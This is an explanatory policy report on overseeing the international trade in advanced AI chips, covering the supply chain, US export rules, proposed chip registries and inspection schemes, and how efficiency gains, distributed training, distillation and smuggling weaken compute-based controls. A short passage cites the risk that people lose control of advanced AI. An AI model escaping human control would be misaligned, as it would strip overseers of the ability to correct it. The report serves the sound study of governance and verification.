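# Government Oversight of the International Trade in Advanced AI Chips

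## How AI chips are made and sold, and what oversight could mean

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the most. Its competitors include Google, AMD and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China. One chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. Chips that run a chatbot can also run military simulations or help to break into computer networks, so governments treat the most powerful ones as sensitive goods. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell them to China.

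Exporting states, chiefly the United States, currently license some sales, but no government or international body keeps a record of where all the chips end up. Whether this arrangement can last is disputed. Much of the dispute concerns how few companies it takes to stop the supply and how quickly chips become hard to trace after they leave the factory.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and analysts now count other chips in H100 equivalents. Nvidia designed the chip with the kind of software sold by two other American firms, Synopsys and Cadence. It then sent the design files abroad for manufacturing because it owns no chip factory. Most of its competitors also outsource manufacturing. Google, for instance, develops its tensor processing units (TPUs) with Broadcom and has other companies make them.

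*AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares such different designs by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five big sellers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000. Huawei shipped 132,000, roughly 3% of the total.

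A factory prints the design, layer upon layer, on a polished silicon wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the pattern with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and no other stage of the chain depends so completely on a single firm. The rest of the factory's equipment comes mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japan is also a major supplier of materials. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an anonymous web chart, puts its share at 55% of the world's wafers and 70% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern.

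TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes the H100. It is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea took 6%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, took 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. TSMC's share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce, another research firm, put it at 72.5% for the second quarter, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects only 44% for the year, using a wider definition that includes companies making their own chips. All these figures cover phone processors and car electronics as well as AI chips. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips alone is higher, above 90% according to the anonymous chart.

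Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an H100 die would be idle most of the time because data would arrive too slowly. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the world's supply, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. The anonymous chart gives SK Hynix 57 to 62% and Samsung about 22%. Those numbers are rough, because the same chart puts TSMC at 66% of the foundry market, well below Counterpoint's figure.

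Joining the memory to the processor is a separate, difficult step called advanced packaging. TSMC dominates this step too. Its process, CoWoS, places the processor die and its memory stacks on a shared slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Zeng reports a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month. Taiwan's ASE Group is another large packaging firm. In 2025, packaging and HBM limited the output of AI chips, while the supply of processor dies was sufficient, according to a March 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A country that can make good processors will therefore still lack AI chips in quantity until it can also get the memory and do the packaging.

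The finished H100 then goes to a server maker, which typically mounts eight of them in one machine. This stage is more open to competition than the earlier ones. Dell and Supermicro of the United States compete with Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, and the assembly plants are in several countries. The chips also become hard to track in trade statistics at this stage. Customs codes group processors, memory and computer assemblies too broadly to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, as the data site World Trade Atlas cautions about its own figures. On a customs form, a rack holding about a million dollars' worth of H100s can look much like any other shipment of computers.

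Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute, the amount of calculation available, at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as the user. Cloud computing customers routinely use chips over a network without ever taking possession of them, which complicates any scheme that tracks only the hardware.

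### How many chips there are

Sales of AI computing power are growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT's release had set off a rush to buy chips, it grew about sixfold a year, doubling in under five months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and suggests that they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

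These rates describe new sales, which add to the stock of chips in use. Early in 2026 the total sold had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The five big sellers had shipped about 4.5 million of those in the last quarter of 2025 alone. By the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom was shipping TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in a quarter, about double the quarter before, according to Venkat Somala and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Because sales are growing this fast, chips less than two years old make up most of the world's AI compute. A government that began recording new sales today would have records of most of the stock fairly soon, even if it never found the older chips.

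An inspector would count physical chips, and there are far fewer of them than the word "chip" suggests. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (a later version with more memory) for 2024. At roughly $25,000 each, they would be worth about $67 billion. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its record quarter, but these were only about 800,000 physical chips.

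All these numbers are estimates by outsiders. Chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, so Epoch AI works from earnings reports, analysts' coverage and the press. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and its estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a cross-check in which its researchers calculate the memory, packaging and wafers that the estimated chip sales would have required, then compare the result with what suppliers could have delivered.

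Records of where the chips went are also incomplete, especially for China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat even the verified figures on Chinese computing capacity as a lower bound, because so little about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

### How the law measures a chip, and whom it reaches

US export law needs a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a games console. The number is total processing performance, or TPP:

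TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers used

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, but its TPP is still about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by the bit length corrects for the fact that chips process short numbers faster than long ones. Without this correction, a seller could make a chip look weaker or stronger by choosing the format. TPP counts "dense" operations. Marketing figures are often twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip half the numbers as zeros.

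| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20, a weakened version for China | 148 | about 2,400 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | about 36,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the control-list entry for AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new entry controlled any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

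TPP does not measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but handles many AI tasks faster because it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth. BIS later added a memory test for some sales to China. Since January 2026, according to Compute Law Blog, it has reviewed direct exports from the United States case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, and the B200 is over both.

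An export licence is a government's permission for one sale abroad, or one class of sales. A company that applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an AI-chip licence has to state the shipment's total TPP and attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally approve no more than the quantity on that order, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A shipment of a thousand H100s would have a total TPP of about 15.8 million. BIS officials then follow a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it, while "case-by-case review" has no default outcome. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China, subject to conditions, including that the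 exporter show that the sale will not reduce the supply for American customers.

Re-export is the onward shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as a server sent from Malaysia to China. US law can require a licence for this even if the item has never been in the United States.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. TSMC may therefore need US permission to ship a chip it made in Taiwan. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes one case in which foundries need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before they send chips to certain blacklisted companies. According to an April notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026),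 BIS also applies presumptions earlier in the supply chain, when advanced processors leave a fabricator or packaging firm. Exporters can overcome these presumptions in several ways, including by working with designers or packagers that BIS has approved.

Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. For AI chips, the licence requirement also covers companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needs the chips licensed just as its parent does. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023. Exporters came to doubt whether it still held after the agency stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed part of it, as Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes. According to Quartz (2026), BIS issued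 guidance that the requirement had applied all along.

### Four meanings of oversight

Oversight currently takes the form of licensing at the border. A government decides before the sale whether a chip may go to a given buyer or country, and after that it relies largely on paperwork. Licensing can be narrow or very broad. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world and for the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) of some leading models. Four months later the agency announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had still not formally withdrawn it by January 2026, as Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The US government has since loosened its licensing for the H200 and,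 in November 2026, imposed new restrictions on AI chips. These changes affected which sales were allowed, but none gave any government an ongoing way to track where the chips are.

Checks on location and use after the sale would provide some of that view, but only some of these checks exist. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and send officials to visit a buyer, but nobody routinely confirms that a chip is still where its owner says it is. Such checks are meant to catch diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its licence or the law does not allow. One of the leading proposals is location verification, a technical test of whether a chip is in or near its declared place. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses whether it would work and at what cost.

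A third possibility is for several exporting states to coordinate their controls, so that a buyer refused by one cannot simply go to another. This already happens to some extent for chipmaking machines, where Dutch and Japanese restrictions are partly aligned with American ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has some forty member states, also agrees common lists of sensitive goods, but each member decides its own licences, and neither Taiwan nor China belongs. No group of exporters issues joint licences for AI chips or pools its sales records. So far, the United States has achieved much of what an agreement might through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to the factory in Taiwan without the need for a common law.

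The most ambitious form of oversight is international. A chip registry would record every advanced AI chip, its owner and its transfers, and an inspectorate would check the entries in person, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Neither exists. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. She finds the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling, but the records alone cannot prove it, because customs offices classify and value goods differently and there is no common ledger for looking up the servers.

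People who argue about "oversight" of the chip trade often mean different items on this list. An exporter who applies for licences will say that oversight began years ago, while an arms-control specialist who is thinking of inspectors will say it has not begun, and both are right. This confusion also affects how people read evidence. A smuggling case is evidence that licensing alone is not enough, which makes it an argument for tracking chips after sale. Permitting H200 sales to China loosens the restrictions, but a registry could still record every chip sold, because tracking where chips are and restricting where they go are separate aims that a government can pursue independently.

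There are two arguments for expecting oversight to grow beyond what exists today. The first is that if advanced AI systems could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or because people lose control of them, governments will have to know who holds the compute to build and run them. The second is that states will control and trace chips to keep them from competitors' armed forces and industries. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this motive in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), when it cited China's military modernisation. The opposing argument is that controls will loosen or become ineffective before anyone sets up broader oversight, because buyers want the chips, sellers want the revenue and governments want chip industries of their own.

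## The argument that the risks of AI require governments to know where the chips are

AI systems could pose dangers, such as helping a small group make a biological weapon. Some researchers conclude that governments should keep track of AI chips, because nobody can train the most capable systems without large numbers of these chips.

Barnett (2026) makes a current version of this argument in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about advanced AI. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a disaster, could substantially help to build another system that does, or could be modified to do either. He is concerned with whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to, and does not assume that they want to today. He thinks losing track of the hardware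 is one of the main ways they could lose that ability.

Anyone who believes that AI will never be that dangerous can reject the argument here. For everyone else, the dispute is about how closely dangerous capabilities depend on having many chips.

### Why chips and not data or code

AI developers need data for a model to learn from, algorithms to do the learning and compute to run them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a particularly good place for governments to step in. Anyone can copy a data set or a piece of code, and the original owner still has it afterwards. A chip is a physical object that comes out of a particular factory. The authors give it four useful properties:

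- Detectability: training and running AI on a large scale often takes thousands of chips in one data centre and a great deal of electricity.
- Excludability: a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas it is much harder to keep people away from data, algorithms or trained models.
- Quantifiability: officials can measure computing power, require reports of it and check them.
- Concentrated supply: a handful of companies dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

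These properties are weaker at small scales and after the sale. A data centre with 100,000 chips is much easier to find than a single server with eight H100s. A seller who can refuse a buyer today has little control over where the chip goes next year. Counting an owner's chips gives an upper limit on what the owner could have trained, but doesn't show what the owner did train. Concentrated supply matters most for tracking, because officials can record new chips as they leave a few factories instead of searching for them later.

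Sastry and colleagues think these properties could help governments see who is developing AI, influence who gets compute and enforce rules. Their examples of ways to see who is developing AI include an international chip registry. They disagree significantly about which measures would be desirable, but they recommend exempting small-scale computing. They also list problems that could defeat the approach: better algorithms and hardware, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and the incentive that controls give people to evade them.

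### From a limit on training to a list of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains what a government would need to enforce a rule on large training runs. Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind. The reasoning has seven steps, which rest on different kinds of support.

1. The most dangerous AI systems will come from the largest training runs. This is an empirical claim, and Shavit acknowledges that researchers disagree about it.
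2. Governments may therefore want to ban runs above a certain size, or require developers to report them or ask permission. This is a political choice.
3. Some companies and governments will break the rule if they expect to get away with it, so somebody has to check. This is a prediction about behaviour. Arms control offers some support for it: under the START treaties Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty about the American ones.
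4. Large runs need large numbers of specialised chips. This is empirical, and true at present.
5. An inspector who examines a chip can find out whether it took part in a forbidden run. This is an engineering claim about a system that Shavit offers as a design, with several parts unsolved.
6. Inspectors can examine only the chips they know about, so somebody has to keep a list of who owns them. This follows logically from the need for inspection.
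7. Such a list is feasible because the chips come from a few factories. This is empirical, and it holds better for new chips than for those already sold.

Shavit argues that inspections are needed because a harmful training run and a useful one look the same from outside. He compares chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, if they run longer in another configuration, material for a bomb. In his design, built-in software on each chip would save a copy of part of the model at random moments and store a short fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a record of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector who found a fingerprint could then check whether the recorded training would have produced it and whether that training followed the rules.

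Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. They would need to find only one that took part in the forbidden run, and a large run occupies many. Shavit gives the number of chips to inspect in each period as:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm ÷ T)

Here H is the permitted number of operations, a is the number one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips on the list. The run must therefore occupy a share H ÷ aTC of the listed chips. Each chip saves f copies a day on average, Tm is the number of days between rounds of inspection, and p is the chance of success that the inspectors want. The formula covers runs that reach at least twice the limit, since a copy saved before a run reaches the limit would not prove that the run exceeded it.

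Larger training runs can be caught with fewer inspections. Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, among 10 million H100s would require 2.43 million inspections a year. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, 400 times as large, would require about 6,000. He also estimates that an agency could police runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, on faster chips than the H100, with 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With Shavit's other assumptions unchanged, a limit of 10^27 operations and a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would require about 1,100 inspections a year.

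That small number is enough only if the list is complete, because a chip missing from the list cannot be sampled, however many inspectors there are. Shavit concedes that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold when he wrote, many without the security features his design needs, and that some might be impossible to find. A training run small enough to need only these chips and ordinary graphics cards could escape detection. He expected the older chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them.

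Under Barnett's version, states would also move all clusters of chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes dangerous training easier, and let rivals verify all of this. He considers it much easier to track new production than to find existing chips. Smuggling makes existing chips harder to find, and governments could too, by stockpiling chips before an expected ban or refusing to let anyone count those in their military data centres.

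Barnett concentrates on training because it takes many more chips than running the finished model. Training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of processor that includes the H100), but a few GPUs in a single cluster can run it. A state that has trained a dangerous model also cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy, since the files for the top open models total about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Watching for misuse after training would mean watching even small clusters.

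### How many missing chips would matter

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10^26 operations, and the compute used for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^27 operations is less than a year and a half away.

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in a real run chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% utilisation, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the number needed is:

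10^27 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000 H100s

This is about 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by early 2026. A registry that accounted for 98% of the world's AI compute would therefore still miss enough for the run, if one developer controlled everything that was missing. That condition would be hard to meet, because some of the missing chips could belong to many small owners who had simply failed to register them.

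The number of chips needed also depends on the type of chip and the time available. The newer B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, so about 130,000 would be enough. Training with 8-bit numbers, if the developer can make it work, would halve either figure. A developer with only 29,000 H100s could complete the run in 1,000 days, but the model would be outdated by then. Those chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days.

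Known gaps in the records are of a similar size. Malaysia's and China's figures for the servers shipped between them in 2024 and 2025 differ by $3.2 billion. At $25,000 each, that would buy roughly 130,000 H100s, assuming the chips accounted for the servers' entire value. If a single buyer had received them all, which nobody has shown, that buyer could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about seven and a half months.

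So a registry with a few per cent of chips missing could still be useful for a limit of 10^27, especially if the missing chips are scattered. But 2,900 H100s are enough to reach a limit of 10^25, and almost any real registry would miss that many. The registry's usefulness therefore depends on which limit separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and on whether that limit changes.

### How fast the number falls

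The number of chips needed to reach a given capability falls over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that took 290,000 H100s would take about 97,000 after one year and 32,000 after two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same rate in an example where a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 required about 1,000 in 2024. The computing power that a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year.

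The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate, and later estimates are mostly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, but he warns that this guess could change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate, which implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months.

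| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | H100s after one year | H100s after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 145,000 | 73,000 |
| 3-fold | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 97,000 | 32,000 |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 48,000 | 8,100 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 29,000 | 2,900 |
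| 60-fold | MIRI | 4,800 | 80 |

If training efficiency doubles each year, then for several years only a very large hidden stock of chips could match today's biggest training runs. If it improves sixtyfold each year, ten ordinary servers would be enough after two years, and no chip registry could prevent such a run.

The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. A common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so each line may have only a few points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. That pair alone would imply an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reverses the method and measures how much capability improves for a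 fixed amount of compute. Its results are no more precise, ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale.

MIRI's figure is also specifically about the compute a later developer needs to reach a capability that another developer has already reached. That is often the relevant case for a developer hiding from inspectors. For example, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the small AI company Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic used about half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. On the assumptions above, 46 H100s could supply that amount in 100 days.

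### Whether the fall is speeding up

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that could bear on this question. They give the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

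This is not a sevenfold increase in efficiency, because larger runs also lower the loss, and a graph of loss against release date cannot separate their effect from that of better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the graph is largely a company catching up, and the graph may flatten again. If research itself has sped up instead, a compute limit set in 2025 could already be too high.

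Loss also leaves out a large part of how models improve. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which published its own loss curve in the same article. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable.

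Reinforcement learning also needs chips, so a rule that counts all operations would cover it. But the total does not reliably track capability either. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. An inspector who watched only for training runs larger than the last one would have missed GPT-5.

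### Whether small developers get the full benefit

Some of the measured gains may be unavailable to anyone with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments comparing older and newer methods at different scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could then come from two innovations that save more compute at larger scales, and the growth in compute would have produced much of the gain.

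This supports the case for tracking chips in two ways. A developer with a small hidden cluster would gain less from each new method than a leading company does, and an international limit on large runs would also slow efficiency gains. But the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation to a scale five orders of magnitude larger. Even a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips would work at scales far above those tested, and nobody has measured how much of the advantage it would lose there.

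Better data may be easier to share. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best public methods on each year's best public data, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs only 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these come to 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, near the bottom of the range in the table. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made enormous runs possible, which again favours developers with many chips. But the data sets in their experiment are public, so a developer in hiding can download them.

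### Many small sites, and help from a rival's model

Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must constantly exchange results, and distance slows the exchange. Distributed training would spread a run over many sites. Barnett's scheme does not monitor small clusters, so someone could carry out a forbidden run by linking many permitted clusters. A run that needs 290,000 H100s could in principle use 290 sites with 1,000 each.

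Barnett describes distributed training as a serious way around a limit but gives no measurements of how large a run it can support or how much efficiency a developer would lose. He suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, and asking intelligence agencies to find the sites. Distributed training mainly threatens rules about cluster size. A registry of every chip would still list those at the 290 sites, although officials would have to notice that the owners were working together. Distributed training therefore makes counting individual chips more important and more expensive.

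Distillation is harder to stop by counting chips. A developer asks a strong model for many answers and trains a weaker one on them, which transfers some of the ability without the original training cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews how well this works. On a mathematics benchmark, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% and a distilled model about a fifth of its size scored 92.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was much wider, at 71.5% to 49.1%. The savings can therefore be large for a narrow skill but are much smaller for broad ability.

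Distillation requires a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on answers from its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from it. Epoch AI's essay concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

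However, distillation requires access to a stronger model, and the company that owns that model can refuse customers or keep its best systems to itself. A limit on the largest training runs would also prevent the stronger model from being built. But counting chips cannot stop a capability from spreading once one company has it and sells access.

### Two replies

Defenders of compute controls answer that more efficient methods also benefit the developers with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that greater efficiency lets more people afford a given capability and also lets the developers with the most compute reach capabilities that nobody had before. Those developers therefore usually encounter a new danger first, which gives them and their governments time to study it and prepare.

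If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use 25 times as much compute in two years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability also falls by two-thirds each year, a hidden developer with 32,000 H100s could by then train a model that would have required 290,000 at the start, but would still be far behind the leaders.

The leaders' head start is useful if the danger lies in being behind, as in a military contest, but less so if a capability is dangerous regardless of who is ahead. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen remains dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. The head start then helps only if somebody uses it to build effective defences, such as vaccines or repairs to vulnerable software. On this reading, tracking chips delays the spread of a dangerous capability but does not prevent it.

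Another reply is that AI takes chips to run as well as to train. A few GPUs are enough for one copy of a model, but a company that wants thousands of AI agents to do research around the clock needs a large stock. Epoch AI's essay on compute-poor developers predicts that this will matter more in the next few years, because companies with more chips can run more of their best AIs on their own research, and could pull ahead even if the gap in compute stays the same. A government that knew where the chips were would then know who could run AI research on this scale.

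Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year for leading models. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. A fixed stock of hidden chips could therefore run roughly three times as many equally capable agents each year. The reply holds for large research programmes, which would still use as many chips as they could get, but it is weak for a single attack that needs only one copy of a model.

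### The gap between American and Chinese models

If capability depends on compute, countries with fewer chips should have weaker models. The best available test is to compare the United States with China, which has about a seventh as much AI compute and has faced American restrictions on its chip purchases since 2022.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of four to 14 months. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks.

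Other measures suggest that the gap is closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3%. These percentages are hard to convert into time, because a few points near the top of a benchmark can represent a lot of work. They are also poor evidence about dangerous capabilities, which ordinary benchmarks do not measure directly.

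Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay's author tentatively guesses that the gap in capability stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute did. In April 2026 the same author thought it unlikely that the gap would narrow much in the next two or three years. The summer's figures do not fit that forecast well, and Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts point to Chinese companies' more efficient methods.

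A rough calculation shows how long a shortage of chips might delay a developer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is a year behind. If distillation reduces that disadvantage by a factor of three, the delay shrinks to about six months, close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI observes. But if the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the same shortage would mean a delay of about 13 months, even with distillation. Compute could therefore explain the whole gap or only part of it, depending on how fast the compute needed falls, which nobody knows well.

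A delay of months matters to the argument about risk only if governments can use it before the capability becomes public. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. A person who downloads such a model does not have to train it and needs only enough chips to run it. Barnett regards the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and Shavit's scheme does not cover the spread of trained models. Even a government that knew where every large cluster was would therefore need some control over which models the clusters' owners publish.

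## The argument that rivalry between states will force oversight

A government may want to control AI chips simply because it thinks that AI will strengthen armed forces and intelligence agencies and that a rival would gain from buying the chips, even if it does not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. This motive has produced most of the law on AI chips so far. According to this argument, companies and rival states will find a gap in every control, governments will be able to close each gap only with a wider control, and they will end up overseeing much more of the trade than they first intended.

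### Why a government would not leave chips to the market

When Nvidia sells an H100, both the company and the buyer gain. If the buyer later uses the chip to design weapons or break into a power grid, other people are harmed, and the chip's price doesn't account for that harm. Governments in a military contest also judge sales differently than traders do. The US government may object to a sale that makes both countries richer if China's armed forces gain more from it than America's do.

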